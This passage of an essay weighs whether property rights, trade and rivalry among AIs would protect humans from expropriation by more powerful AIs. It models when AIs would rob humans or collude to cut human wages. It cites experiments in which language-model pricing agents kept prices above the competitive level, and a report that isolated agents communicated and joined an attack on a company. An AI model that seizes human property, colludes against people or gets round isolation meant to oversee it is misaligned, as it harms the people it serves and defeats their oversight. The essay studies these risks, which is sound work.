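Filan asks why a company would pay to build an AI that could demand wages. Assadi answers that companies would build only AIs that willingly hand over much of their pay. Alternatively, he says, the law could give the company a share of it. Filan objects that a company able to train such an AI could instead train it to treat people well, which would make property rights much less important. Assadi mostly agrees, but he expects the values of later generations of AIs to drift, and wants the property system to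 be in place when that happens.

### An illustrative calculation

Whether AIs would lose more than they gained depends on how much humans own and how insecure the AIs would become. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth and *N* equally rich AIs own the rest, so that each AI has (1 − *h*)/*N*. If the AIs take everything humans own and split it equally, each gains *h*/*N*. Suppose that doing so also creates a probability *q* that property among AIs later breaks down, and that in a breakdown each AI loses a fraction ℓ of its own original wealth. Each AI then expects to lose *q*ℓ(1 − *h*)/*N*. The number of AIs cancels out, and taking pays only if

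*h*/(1 − *h*) > *q*ℓ.

The left-hand side is 0.111 when *h* is 10 per cent and 0.0101 when *h* is 1 per cent. The table shows how likely a breakdown would have to be to deter the AIs. The 80 per cent loss comes from Assadi's figure for Soviet industry, and the other numbers are arbitrary.

| Human share of wealth | Needed if a breakdown costs each AI 25% | Needed if it costs 50% | Needed if it costs 80% |
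|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 22% | 14% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

People are safer when they own a smaller share of wealth, because there is less to steal. They could still be wealthy. If total wealth grew a thousandfold, 1 per cent of it would be ten times everything that exists today. Hanson has this kind of retirement in mind.

When AIs first become strong enough to rob people, humans would still own most things, so *h* would exceed one half. The left-hand side of the same inequality would then be above 1, while *q*ℓ can never be more than 1, so even the certainty of losing everything they had would not deter the AIs. During that period people would have to rely on something else, such as their ability to fight back or the AIs' need for their work.

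The calculation leaves out the damage from fighting, which would make taking less attractive. It also assumes that the AIs are equal. Suppose the strongest AIs own 30 per cent of all wealth, humans own 10 per cent, and the strongest keep everything they take. They would gain a third of what they already have, so *q*ℓ would have to reach 0.33 to stop them. The weaker AIs would face the risk of a breakdown without getting any of the humans' wealth, so they would have reason to side with the humans.

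### Would AIs expect to be next?

The calculation takes *q* as given, but whether robbing humans would make AIs feel less secure at all is the most doubtful part of the argument. (An AI "fears" being next, in this sense, if it predicts a higher chance of losing its property and acts on the prediction.)

Filan doubts that the reasoning about Alaska carries over to AIs. Alaskans would put up some resistance, and people in other states are in much the same position, so they have good reason to worry. But an AI that does valuable work is in a different position from a human who does none, so AIs could rob those who produce nothing and spare everyone else. A working AI would then have no reason to work less, and *q* would be close to zero.

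Assadi imagines three kinds of AI, A, B and C, ordered from weakest to strongest. When humans have become useless, the A AIs still have jobs. But newer models will eventually make them obsolete too, leaving them with savings and no work, like the humans. A rule that takes property from the useless is therefore bad for anyone who expects to become useless. Assadi also suggests that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, although he doesn't want to rely on this. Filan points out that people would prefer to build AIs with no such wish.

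The reply is good if AIs expect to be replaced and care enough about it. Suppose an A AI expects to be obsolete in ten years and has a yearly discount factor of 0.9. A loss then counts for only about 35 per cent of the same loss today. In the example where humans own 1 per cent of wealth and an AI would lose half of what it has in a breakdown, the probability of breakdown needed to deter the AI from taking human wealth rises from 2 to almost 6 per cent.

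An AI might also expect upgrades that keep it useful. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded in the same way, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan accepts that such a copy would still be human, but he thinks AIs would be easier to improve because engineers can record how they trained an AI and design it for later changes, whereas nobody designed the brain for updates. Filan also wonders whether progress might one day end. Assadi says fashions would still change then, so an AI that is best at making one kind of toy bracelet could be out of work when children want another. He admits this is speculative.

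The C AIs may never become obsolete. Filan imagines that they do 60 per cent of all work, weaker AIs do the other 40 per cent and humans do none. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs, having seen what happened to the humans, might strike or demand higher pay, and the C AIs could then lose more than they gained from robbing the humans. But the C AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Filan thinks AIs would be more tempted by conquest than the Americans who conquered Alaska, because the Americans could not fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi replies that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could blow up their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. Some repetitive jobs may also always suit small, cheap models, in which case the C AIs would have to replace the ones they destroyed.

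Filan thinks it is an open question whether valuable computers would stay easy to break. Either way, humans would depend on the leverage of the weaker AIs, who would have to see the robbery as a warning to themselves. If they thought humans were a special case, they would have no reason to strike.

### Pigs, ants and the ice-cream seller

Filan also objects that Assadi mostly compares AIs and humans to stronger and weaker groups of people, when the gap could be more like the one between people and animals, whose land people freely take. Drawing on an argument by the researcher Katja Grace, Assadi replies that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't talk to them. If ants could understand an offer, people could pay them to clean the insides of pipes. AIs and humans can talk to each other, so they don't face this obstacle.

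People understand companies and contracts, but AIs might organise their economy around concepts that no human could follow, and find it too much work to explain what they wanted done. Assadi responds by comparing Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's legal structure or its software, and might not after ten years of lessons, yet Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. He takes part in the economy at the level he understands. Assadi adds the condition that both sides must have started out in the same system of property.

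A simpler explanation for the ice-cream seller's safety is that Amazon answers to a government with courts and police. The example shows that a large gap in sophistication need not lead to theft when someone stronger than both sides enforces the law. In the world Assadi describes, the AIs would collectively be the strongest party, so the question is why they would enforce the law on behalf of humans.

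Filan raises pigs as a harder case. He argues that animals do grasp, in some sense, that they don't want to be killed, and people kill them anyway. If fear of setting a bad precedent deterred the strong, people would already be sparing pigs so that future AIs would spare people. Assadi objects that pigs don't respect anyone's rights either, so there is no reciprocity. But as Filan says, the argument relied on what the strong would fear from those who are stronger still, not on how the victim behaves. Assadi's next point seems better to me. He says most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will certainly know that newer AIs are coming.

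Filan's impression is that people who work on the risks of AI are more often vegetarian than the general public, but that most of them still eat meat. They are the people most aware of the supposed precedent, so their diet offers a rare chance to ask whether fear of a later, stronger group restrains anyone, and so far it has restrained few of them. This is only one man's impression of a small group, whose members might reasonably doubt that AIs would ever draw conclusions from their diet. Pigs have also never held property titles in a system that people use among themselves, so killing them doesn't call anyone's title into question.

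### A rule that covers only AIs

Assadi's point about obsolescence explains why AIs would not want a rule that denied property rights to useless owners, but not why they would object to one that denied them only to humans. An obsolete AI could keep its savings under a rule that permanently protected every AI's property but no human's. Under such a rule, AIs would get most of what they want from property, plus the humans' wealth.

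Whether shared property rules would keep protecting humans depends on whether the AIs believe that robbing humans would not lead to robbing other AIs. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in a smaller conflict. Anyone who wants to break the commitment has to win over agents who hold most of the power before the rest find out and punish them. That is hard among millions of agents of similar strength, and much easier if three of them have as much power as everyone else combined. On this account, humans' weakness doesn't matter as long as there are enough strong agents who find it hard to organise against humans.

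An obvious dividing line between AIs and humans makes it easier for AIs to organise a robbery of humans. If every AI expects the others to side against humans, they don't need to conspire in secret. A clear line also reduces each AI's fear of being robbed next. When no similar line divides the remaining AIs, robbing humans can look like "a good stopping point on a slippery slope". In the calculation above, the line would lower *q*.

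A property rule that protected only AIs would be most stable if AIs were much more like one another than like people. Its stability would therefore depend more on how varied the AIs were than on how many there were. A million copies of one model would have no obvious way to divide themselves further after robbing the humans. If the AIs came instead from a dozen rival companies, in several generations and many sizes, they could divide along any of those lines, and an older model from a small company could easily imagine being the next to lose its property.

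To rob only humans, AIs would also need a line between humans and AIs that was easy to draw. Assadi recalls Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it drew the line somewhere he had not expected and went after Christians of Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. AIs could have the same trouble with digital copies of human brains, people with AI implants or companies that humans and AIs own together. If a pension fund owned half of a factory and an AI owned the other half, seizing the fund's share would give the AI a partner it had not chosen, and an AI that had lent money to the fund would lose its loan. With enough arrangements like these, AIs could not rob humans without also robbing one another.

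This is why several of these writers want humans and AIs to live under the same laws. The LessWrong essay favors a vast range of robots and human-robot mixtures and warns against separate legal systems. In 1994, Hanson advised letting uploads (human minds copied into computers) live and trade under the same institutions as everyone else, without taxing them specially or treating them as property. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* repeats this advice. Assadi adds that denying rights to AIs would itself divide the world into humans and AIs, and points to slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people.

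Assadi also doubts that AIs would draw the line between themselves and humans. Most ways of dividing the world don't lead to wars, let alone wars of extermination, and he sees no reason to expect AIs to unite against humans in particular when mixed coalitions are possible. But AIs could adopt an AI-only rule without a war of extermination, just by ceasing to enforce human titles. Assadi himself infers from the history of conquest that expropriation is more likely if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appears suddenly. A group of AIs that were far better at coordinating than everyone else would also be a danger, even if there were many different AIs.

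*Might law save us from uncaring AI* observes that it isn't hard to steal from minorities under the guise of justice. For example, AIs could leave human titles alone and tax human holdings by 2 per cent a year. If those holdings did not otherwise grow, people would have about 36 per cent of them left after fifty years. Few AIs would see such a tax as the end of property, especially if retired AIs were exempt. AIs' fear of being expropriated next works best against sudden and total expropriation, the kind Assadi's examples describe.

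### Trade with AIs that still need people

Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to own property, but for a different reason. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, they suppose that humans and AIs each get 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, as the model predicts, each gets 1,000. They think current law creates this situation because it lets a company delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's, and the AI can pursue its own goals only if it prevents that.

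Giving AIs a right not to be switched off would not reliably keep the peace, because it moves value from humans to AIs without creating any. For peace to hold, the AIs would have to get more than 1,000 and humans would have to keep more than 3,000. A total of 5,000 is enough to meet both conditions. If the payoff for a lone attack were 3,999, it would not be enough, although the situation would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Humans would also be tempted to take back a right that transferred so much of their value to AIs.

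Both sides gain from a contract. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a small exchange between a human and an AI is worth 3 to each, and a court makes cheating unprofitable. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. A court could enforce a contract to swap some computing power for a vaccine, but a contract not to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. AIs also need property rights to keep what they earn, and the right to sue for damage so that nobody can extort it from them.

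Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed, but this is true only for very patient parties. With a discount factor of 0.999 per exchange, an endless series of exchanges worth 3 each is worth 3,000 today, less than the 5,000 from attacking. For trade to be worth more than attacking, the factor would have to be above 0.9994. If the two sides traded once a day, an AI would have to value a gain a year from now at at least about 80 per cent of the same gain today. More frequent or more valuable trades would lower that percentage.

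Contracts also don't remove the danger of mutual attack. A side that expects to be attacked still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by continuing to trade. With contracts, peace is the best outcome for both sides, but each has to trust the other to choose it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge a problem of this kind when they relax the assumption that law constrains both sides, and they argue that law would then help as a focal point. Here their argument depends on shared expectations, much as Assadi's does.

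As evidence that trade promotes peace, they cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment arguably supports Assadi more than them, because the Israelis gained a financial stake without working for anyone. But in both cases the two sides were human, and neither was thousands of times more productive than the other.

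Salib and Goldstein's model works only if people have something to sell. AIs might trade peacefully for human land or minerals for a while, but once they had bought those, peace would depend on human labour. Salib and Goldstein accept that if AIs then needed nothing from people, the AIs' best strategy would be to seize what people had left. Like Smith, they make an exception for energy. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, but one short of energy would do better to take the power supply.

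However, their model doesn't depend on there being many AIs. It treats all AIs as a single player, which they suggest may be realistic if the first highly capable system consists of millions of copies with the same goals. So a single AI that needed people could have reason to trade with them. On Assadi's account, many AIs could have reason to respect people's property even if they didn't need people. Neither argument covers a single AI that has no use for people's work.

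Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson make a broader case for a world of many powers in their book *Gaming the Future*. They argue that people deal with one another voluntarily only if they expect to be better off by their own standards, so a society built on voluntary dealings can benefit its members without getting them to agree on what is good. They would rather add AIs to such a society, with many powers keeping one another in check, than trust one system to have the right goals. But this requires that people be able to say no. A human's refusal would protect them only if enough of the powers were prepared to defend it, because humans would be weak and the other powers could easily ignore it. A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* thought Hanson's shared law might work if AIs were plentiful and competed with one another, but only if it included effective ways to stop power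 from becoming centralised.

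## Whether many AIs would act as one

Rival AIs can protect people only while they remain rivals. A person gains little from having a hundred possible employers if they have all agreed on what to pay. Property rules that keep a hundred AIs at peace also lose their purpose if the AIs find another way to avoid fighting. A multipolar world could end either because the AIs combine into a bloc or because one of them becomes strong enough to overrule the rest.

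### Why rational parties fail to agree

AIs would not necessarily combine just because they were more rational than people. Those who expect them to often argue that people fail to cooperate because they are irrational. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), explains why rational parties can fail too. War is costly, so for every war there is some settlement that would have left both sides better off. An explanation of war between rational parties has to show why they couldn't reach one.

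Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute a group of power plants worth 100. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight, which would cost each side 10. A then expects to get 60 from fighting and B expects 20, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 60 and 80 to fighting.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why such a deal might fail. One is private information. Suppose B has secret defences that raise its own chance of winning to 60 per cent. B now expects 50 from fighting, while A still expects 60, so no split of 100 satisfies both. B could tell A about the defences, but a weak B would make the same claim to get better terms, so A has little reason to believe it. Letting A inspect the defences might show A how to overcome them.

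The other reason is that the parties can't commit to keeping a deal. Even if both prefer a deal to fighting, one may refuse it if the other would later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. Fearon is less persuaded by a third explanation, that some things can't be divided, because the parties can usually compensate each other with side payments or take turns.

Assadi argues that AIs would still have trouble coordinating because of private information and the inability to commit to agreements, neither of which comes from stupidity. AIs planning to rob humans would have to agree on how to share the proceeds, even though each would know things about its own strength that the others didn't. Each would also have to trust the others not to turn on it afterwards.

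### Copies, shared weights and treaty bots

AIs might overcome these obstacles in ways that people can't. If they were all copies of one model, each could predict another's response by working out its own. But two copies that had worked for different owners for a year would have different memories, resources and instructions, and either might gain by misreporting them.

AIs could also show one another their source code or their weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a neural network responds. If an AI's code provably made it keep a promise, others could check the code instead of trusting the promise. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and are more like brains than software whose behaviour engineers can prove. He grants that sharing weights may help somewhat, but he isn't sure it would give AIs an advantage over people, who could have their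 brains scanned.

That comparison seems too generous to people. Nobody can yet simulate a person from a brain scan to see what they would do, but anyone with an AI's weights and enough computing power can run the AI. In his conversation with Filan, Assadi agrees that simulating a possible partner would be useful, and says that before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate them in a thousand situations to see whether they would defraud him. He says human minds copied into computers could be tested this way too. Filan expects testing AIs to be much cheaper, but Assadi doubts the cost would matter much with so much capital at stake.

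Simulation would help with both of Fearon's obstacles, because it could reveal how capable a party was and whether it would keep its word. But an AI that handed over its weights to be simulated would also let a rival practise deceiving or attacking it. The weights alone would also not reveal the AI's current memories and instructions.

Assadi finds treaty bots the most intriguing of the proposed remedies. A treaty bot is an AI that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. He thinks it could fail if one party hides a back door in it during construction, or if a less sophisticated party can't help design it or inspect it properly. If AIs invited humans to join such a treaty, humans would probably be the party that couldn't inspect the bot.

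A treaty bot would also have to be strong enough to punish any member that broke the agreement. If it could overrule all the members together, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and the AIs would have given up the multipolar world to make their promises reliable.

### Could AIs coordinate in ways people cannot?

Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do now, but he doesn't expect coordination problems to disappear, since they have been common throughout the history of life. Filan thinks AIs could make a larger jump, like the one humans made with language, which gave them a way of coordinating that other animals lack. Humans were the first species on Earth to build a technological civilisation, which suggests that they are only just capable of it. He argues that it would therefore be a strange coincidence if they already had every important means of coordination.

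Assadi answers that humans may have been cleverer than civilisation required, for example because they had evolved to aim projectiles, and had to wait for some other condition to change. He also thinks communication might keep improving without another jump of the same kind. Amazon already coordinates far better than the ice-cream seller and still leaves him alone. Filan accepts this as a good reason to think such jumps are rare, but not that none are left.

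Further jumps might not be bad for humans. If AIs expected several more, they would have reason to fear being next. Some AIs might also miss a jump but still do useful work. Filan thinks it is as unlikely that exactly one jump remains as that none do. But he points out that the jumps must end eventually, and humans would then have to hope that the best coordinators didn't want to provoke a strike by the others.

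Assadi and Filan also discuss what the next jump might be. One idea is that AIs could merge, perhaps by averaging the weights of two models. Assadi doesn't see what this would be for, and neither he nor Filan thinks it is widely used. Another idea is acausal coordination, in which two parties cooperate without communicating because each can work out what the other would do. In Filan's example, two people in different galaxies each do something the other values because each has reasoned that the other will do so only if they do. Assadi finds this plausible when the parties know enough to simulate each other. He rejects it when they know nothing about each other, because anyone could then imagine a being with any preferences and feel obliged to trade with it.

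### Cartels that need no treaty

AIs could hold down human pay without any of these tools. Parties that deal with each other repeatedly can keep an agreement that nobody enforces, as long as each expects to lose more later by cheating than it would gain now.

Let *C* be what each AI gains per period when all of them keep the agreement, and *D* what an AI gains in the period when it cheats. Suppose the others respond by competing forever after, which leaves each AI with *N* per period. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement is worth *C*/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth *D* + δ*N*/(1 − δ). The same algebra as in Thompson's model of skimming shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good when

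δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*).

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition for two sellers who fix a price. Here, patience helps AIs keep people's pay down, whereas in Thompson's model a patient AI leaves people more.

In Mohseni's bidding model with θ = 0.5, rival bidding gives people half of all resources and leaves each AI with 0.5 (*N*). Suppose the two AIs instead agree to offer people 10 per cent, the least that keeps them working. The AI that gets the workers keeps 0.9 and pays the other 0.2, which leaves each with 0.7 (*C*). The employer could cheat by withholding the payment, and the other AI could cheat by offering people slightly more than 10 per cent. Either way, the cheating AI ends up with about 0.9 (*D*). The agreement therefore holds if δ is at least 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Under the agreement, human welfare falls from 0.92 to 0.39,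 the same as under a single AI that dictated terms.

With more AIs, each receives a smaller share of the gain from the agreement and has more reason to cheat. An AI might also cheat in secret, for example by promising workers something extra. In a second version of their model, Keppo and colleagues let each seller's cheating go unnoticed some of the time. If the chance of detection is ρ, the condition becomes

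δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *C* + ρ(*C* − *N*)).

The table extends this to more than two AIs and shows the lowest discount factor at which the agreement holds in the bidding example.

| Number of AIs | Cheating always noticed | Noticed half the time | Noticed one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

These thresholds apply to a single round of bidding, so they are less demanding than they look. If a hundred AIs bid once a day and always noticed cheating, a daily discount factor of 0.99 would be enough. An AI with that factor values a gain a year from now at only 2.6 per cent of the same gain today, so even a very impatient AI could keep to the agreement. If the AIs noticed cheating only one time in ten, they would need to value next year's gain at about 69 per cent of today's. Secrecy among AIs could therefore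 raise human pay more than a large number of AIs would.

The condition shows when an agreement can last, but not whether AIs would reach one. They would have to settle on the same low wage, possibly without discussing it, and competing is also a stable outcome. A newcomer could hire everyone at 11 per cent, so the members would have to bring it into the agreement, keep it out of the market or match its offer.

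### Strict rules inside a bloc, none outside

A cartel only lowers the price of human work, but a bloc could also stop respecting what humans own. Assadi considers whether AIs might replace today's property rules with ones that protect only agents with superhuman coordination skills.

Such a bloc could keep exact records of what each member owned, let members inspect one another, and settle disputes through a treaty bot. Agents that couldn't open themselves to inspection or bind themselves to the treaty couldn't join, so humans would be left out even without a rule against them. Members could still invest and trade with confidence because their holdings would be secure.

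This would make human property less safe. In one case from the previous section's table, a 2 per cent chance that property among AIs would break down was enough to deter them from robbing humans. AIs that could verify one another's intentions might well reduce that chance below 2 per cent. More reliable promises within the bloc would give its members less reason to fear that robbing outsiders would set a precedent for robbing one another.

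Assadi thinks such a rule would be hard to adopt if AIs differed widely in how well they coordinated, because there would be no obvious cut-off. An AI that only just qualified might fail a stricter test later. The rule would also exclude weaker AIs that still did useful work, so humans would have allies that could withhold that work.

He adds that as long as AIs predict one another's behaviour from past behaviour, the reasoning behind property rights will still constrain them. If an AI had helped to rob outsiders, its partners could hold that against it. This objection weakens as inspection and simulation improve, because the AIs would then have better evidence about one another than past behaviour.

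### Language models that set prices

Researchers have tested whether AI agents keep prices up when they can't talk to one another. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer began this work with language models in 2024. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they tested whether the agents would set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. They used GPT-4 agents in a market with two sellers, and the agents soon raised prices. The size of the effect depended on apparently harmless details of wording, and the agents' written plans often mentioned wanting to avoid price wars.

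In that experiment the sellers all ran on the same model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) varied which models ran the four sellers in a market, using the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, each set to its minimum reasoning. Lee tested eleven combinations, each with 20 runs of 200 rounds. The sellers were instructed to seek high long-run profit, with no mention of coordination.

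The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and a monopoly would charge 2.05. Each seller earns 0.08 per round at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. A seller that undercuts to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly price earns 0.34. With these figures, the cartel condition requires a discount factor of at least 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54.

Lee measured what share of a monopoly's extra profit the sellers captured. Four Claude sellers captured 79 per cent, four Gemini sellers 72 per cent and four DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. Four GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted too high and did not settle in any of the 20 runs. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts. Copies of the same model therefore don't coordinate automatically, even when all of them would profit from it.

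Mixing the models made no significant difference on average. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92 per cent, more than markets with either model alone. Markets with one seller of each kind captured only 2 per cent, and half of those runs ended near the competitive price. None of the differences for particular mixtures remained significant after Lee's main correction for testing several at once, although the result for the market with all four models did under a second test. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think buying AIs from different companies would be enough to prevent collusion.

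The high prices don't seem to have depended on the threat of punishment that the cartel condition assumes. After the first 30 rounds, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude seller only 18 per cent. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the DeepSeek sellers settled on prices about six cents lower and took a quarter of the monopoly gain from their partners round after round. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, prices stuck at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. These agents acted alike largely because they shared habits, which sometimes harmed all of them.

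Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers' circumstances instead. They used a mid-sized open model based on DeepSeek-R1 and ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. Two patient sellers settled on prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one seller was told to care only about immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one could not see the other's past prices. AIs could also differ in ability and still act together. When a model with 32 billion weights was paired with one of 14 billion, the larger model took the lead, the smaller one followed, and prices ended 21 per cent above the competitive level, almost the same as for the two patient sellers.

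Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion breaks down as the number of sellers grows, but they calculate their percentages for every market from the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last column of the table below uses the competitive price for the actual number of sellers. Lee gives this price for four sellers, and the prices for three and five come from the same demand formula.

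| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

By this measure, four sellers kept prices up as well as two did, though they took almost three times as long to settle. Five sellers never settled within 1,000 rounds, and the figure given for them is the lowest price offered in the last round. Adding sellers made collusion slower and less stable, but the experiment doesn't show that five are enough to restore competition.

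Whether AI agents act as one may depend more on what they can see than on how many there are. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where the cheaper of two sellers gets all the customers. Agents that set a price every round after seeing the full record of both sellers' prices kept prices well above cost. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and updated their pricing every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. In a related market, the researchers changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices most, while changing the format of the agents' answers made little difference. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

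Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Lee notes that competition law generally requires an agreement, and these agents made none. If AIs were hiring people, publishing every wage offer might help workers find the best one, but it would also help the AIs keep wages down without discussing them.

Outside the laboratory, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated and joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

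We can learn little from this evidence about independent AIs with different goals. The pricing agents all had instructions to earn profit, and all could gain from the same higher price. Even the impatient seller differed from its partner only in how strongly it preferred earlier profit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a single developer. An AI whose goal was to use human land for solar panels and one whose goal was human flourishing would have no such common interest. Agreeing on a price is also much simpler than agreeing to overthrow a property system and divide the proceeds. The experiments do show that AIs can sometimes keep prices high without a treaty, shared weights or even communication.

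### Models that favour model-written text

AIs could also disadvantage people without coordinating, if each separately preferred to deal with other AIs. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between two products or two academic papers, one described by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the item described by a machine. The researchers also asked people to choose, to see whether the machine-written descriptions were simply better. They warn that AI agents with this preference could discriminate against humans in general if they made important economic decisions.

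*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines the results by which model wrote each text and which model chose it, and finds no detectable sign that models favour their own writing over other models'. This fits a single bloc of AIs better than rival factions, because the models share a preference for machine-written text over human-written text. But a preference for how a description is written is not the same as loyalty to other AIs, and a human seller could get round it by having a model write the description.

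Models also seem to favour AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate salaries and found that changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10 per cent. This bias could steer students and investors towards the AI industry, but the beneficiaries would be human. None of these studies shows models making sacrifices for one another, as members of a bloc might have to.

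### One AI pulling ahead

A multipolar world could also end without any agreement if one AI pulled ahead through runaway self-improvement, with each version doing AI research faster than the last. Assadi considers the model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth the most sophisticated account of this process. The model depends on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates into what they call a software intelligence explosion if *r* is above 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

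A simplified version shows why 1 is the dividing line. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed supply of chips, so that doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the research they do each month. Suppose also that the first doubling takes twelve months. If *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next three would take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the next two would take 24 and 48 months. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling would take twelve months.

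Estimates of *r* are very uncertain. In fields with reliable measurements, such as soybean yields, *r* is usually below 1, although estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. Of the software estimates Davidson collected, Assadi most trusts the lowest, which is for computer chess, because it uses a continuous record of changes to the program Stockfish. He thinks there is perhaps a 50 per cent chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research.

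Assadi's estimate for an actual explosion is much lower, at 5 to 10 per cent, because recent progress also relied on more chips and more data. An explosion would happen too fast for anyone to build many new chips, and the AIs would have to produce all their own data. They could discover new facts about chess from inside a data centre, but not new facts about geography. This is a good reason to expect *r* to be lower during an explosion than it has been recently. The size of the drop is a matter of judgement, and Assadi gives no calculation for going from 50 per cent to 5 or 10.

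Even if *r* were above 1, one developer would not necessarily leave the others behind, since its rivals' research would accelerate too. But a short delay would matter more. If a rival stays three months behind, the leader's AI is about 19 per cent more efficient when efficiency doubles every year, and eight times as efficient when it doubles every month. The leader would also need enough chips, power and robots to turn better software into control over everyone else, and rivals might steal its weights or make similar discoveries soon afterwards. But an AI could also become dominant without an intelligence explosion, by buying or seizing most of the world's computing power.

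Rivals might attack the leader before it gets further ahead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. It emphasizes commitment problems. The leading state could promise to share the benefits, but its rivals might not trust it to keep the promise once it was ahead. Rival AIs would have the same reason to attack early, or to combine against the leader. If they combined and won, humans might have to deal with a bloc instead of a single dominant AI.

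## What a single dominant system would want from humans

Assadi concedes that his argument for property fails if one AI pulls ahead of the others or a bloc of AIs holds together. A lone agent has nobody to coordinate with. If an AI could kill all humans by itself and build nanotechnology in three days, he writes, it would have "no instrumental reason not to steal everything", meaning that respecting human property would not help it reach any of its goals. The same would be true of a bloc whose members trusted one another completely.

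Thompson mentions an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that an AI built to make paperclips might not try to seize all resources, because it would have to delegate the task to other AIs and might be unable to control them. Thompson sets this aside by assuming an AI strong enough to control its helpers. Even if Gans is right, this risk would protect people only if the AI needed helpers that could threaten it in order to rob them.

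But Assadi's second reason why robbery yields little is that people stop producing what they expect to lose. This holds for any number of AIs, as long as the robber wants what its victims would have produced. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this idea.

### The bandit who settles down

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) traces the theory to Olson's reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country and taxed it heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army against roving bandits, and most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Olson wanted to know why people would prefer a warlord who stayed and kept stealing from them through taxes.

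A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit would get whatever he left. People who expect this produce very little. A *stationary bandit*, who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, collects more in the long run by taking a fixed part of what people produce and letting them keep the rest. He also has reason to prevent murder, because it leaves him fewer people to tax, and to provide other public goods if they raise taxable income enough. Olson calls this stake in his subjects' output an *encompassing interest*. He compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf, but doesn't discuss the fact that ranchers also decide when to slaughter their cattle.

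Suppose people would produce 100 if nobody taxed them, and that output falls by one for every percentage point of tax. A 20 per cent tax raises 16, and so does an 80 per cent tax, because people then produce only 20. The ruler collects the most at 50 per cent, when people produce 50, hand over 25 and keep 25. They are much better off than under roving bandits, but have only a quarter of what they would have with no ruler and no bandits.

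The ruler's interest in public goods is similarly limited. He receives half of any increase in output, so he spends money only on things that raise output by at least twice their cost. If a clinic cost 10 and raised output by 15, he would get back 7.5 and would not build it. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) formalizes the theory, in which a bandit leader with a monopoly over crime limits his own theft and pays for public goods.

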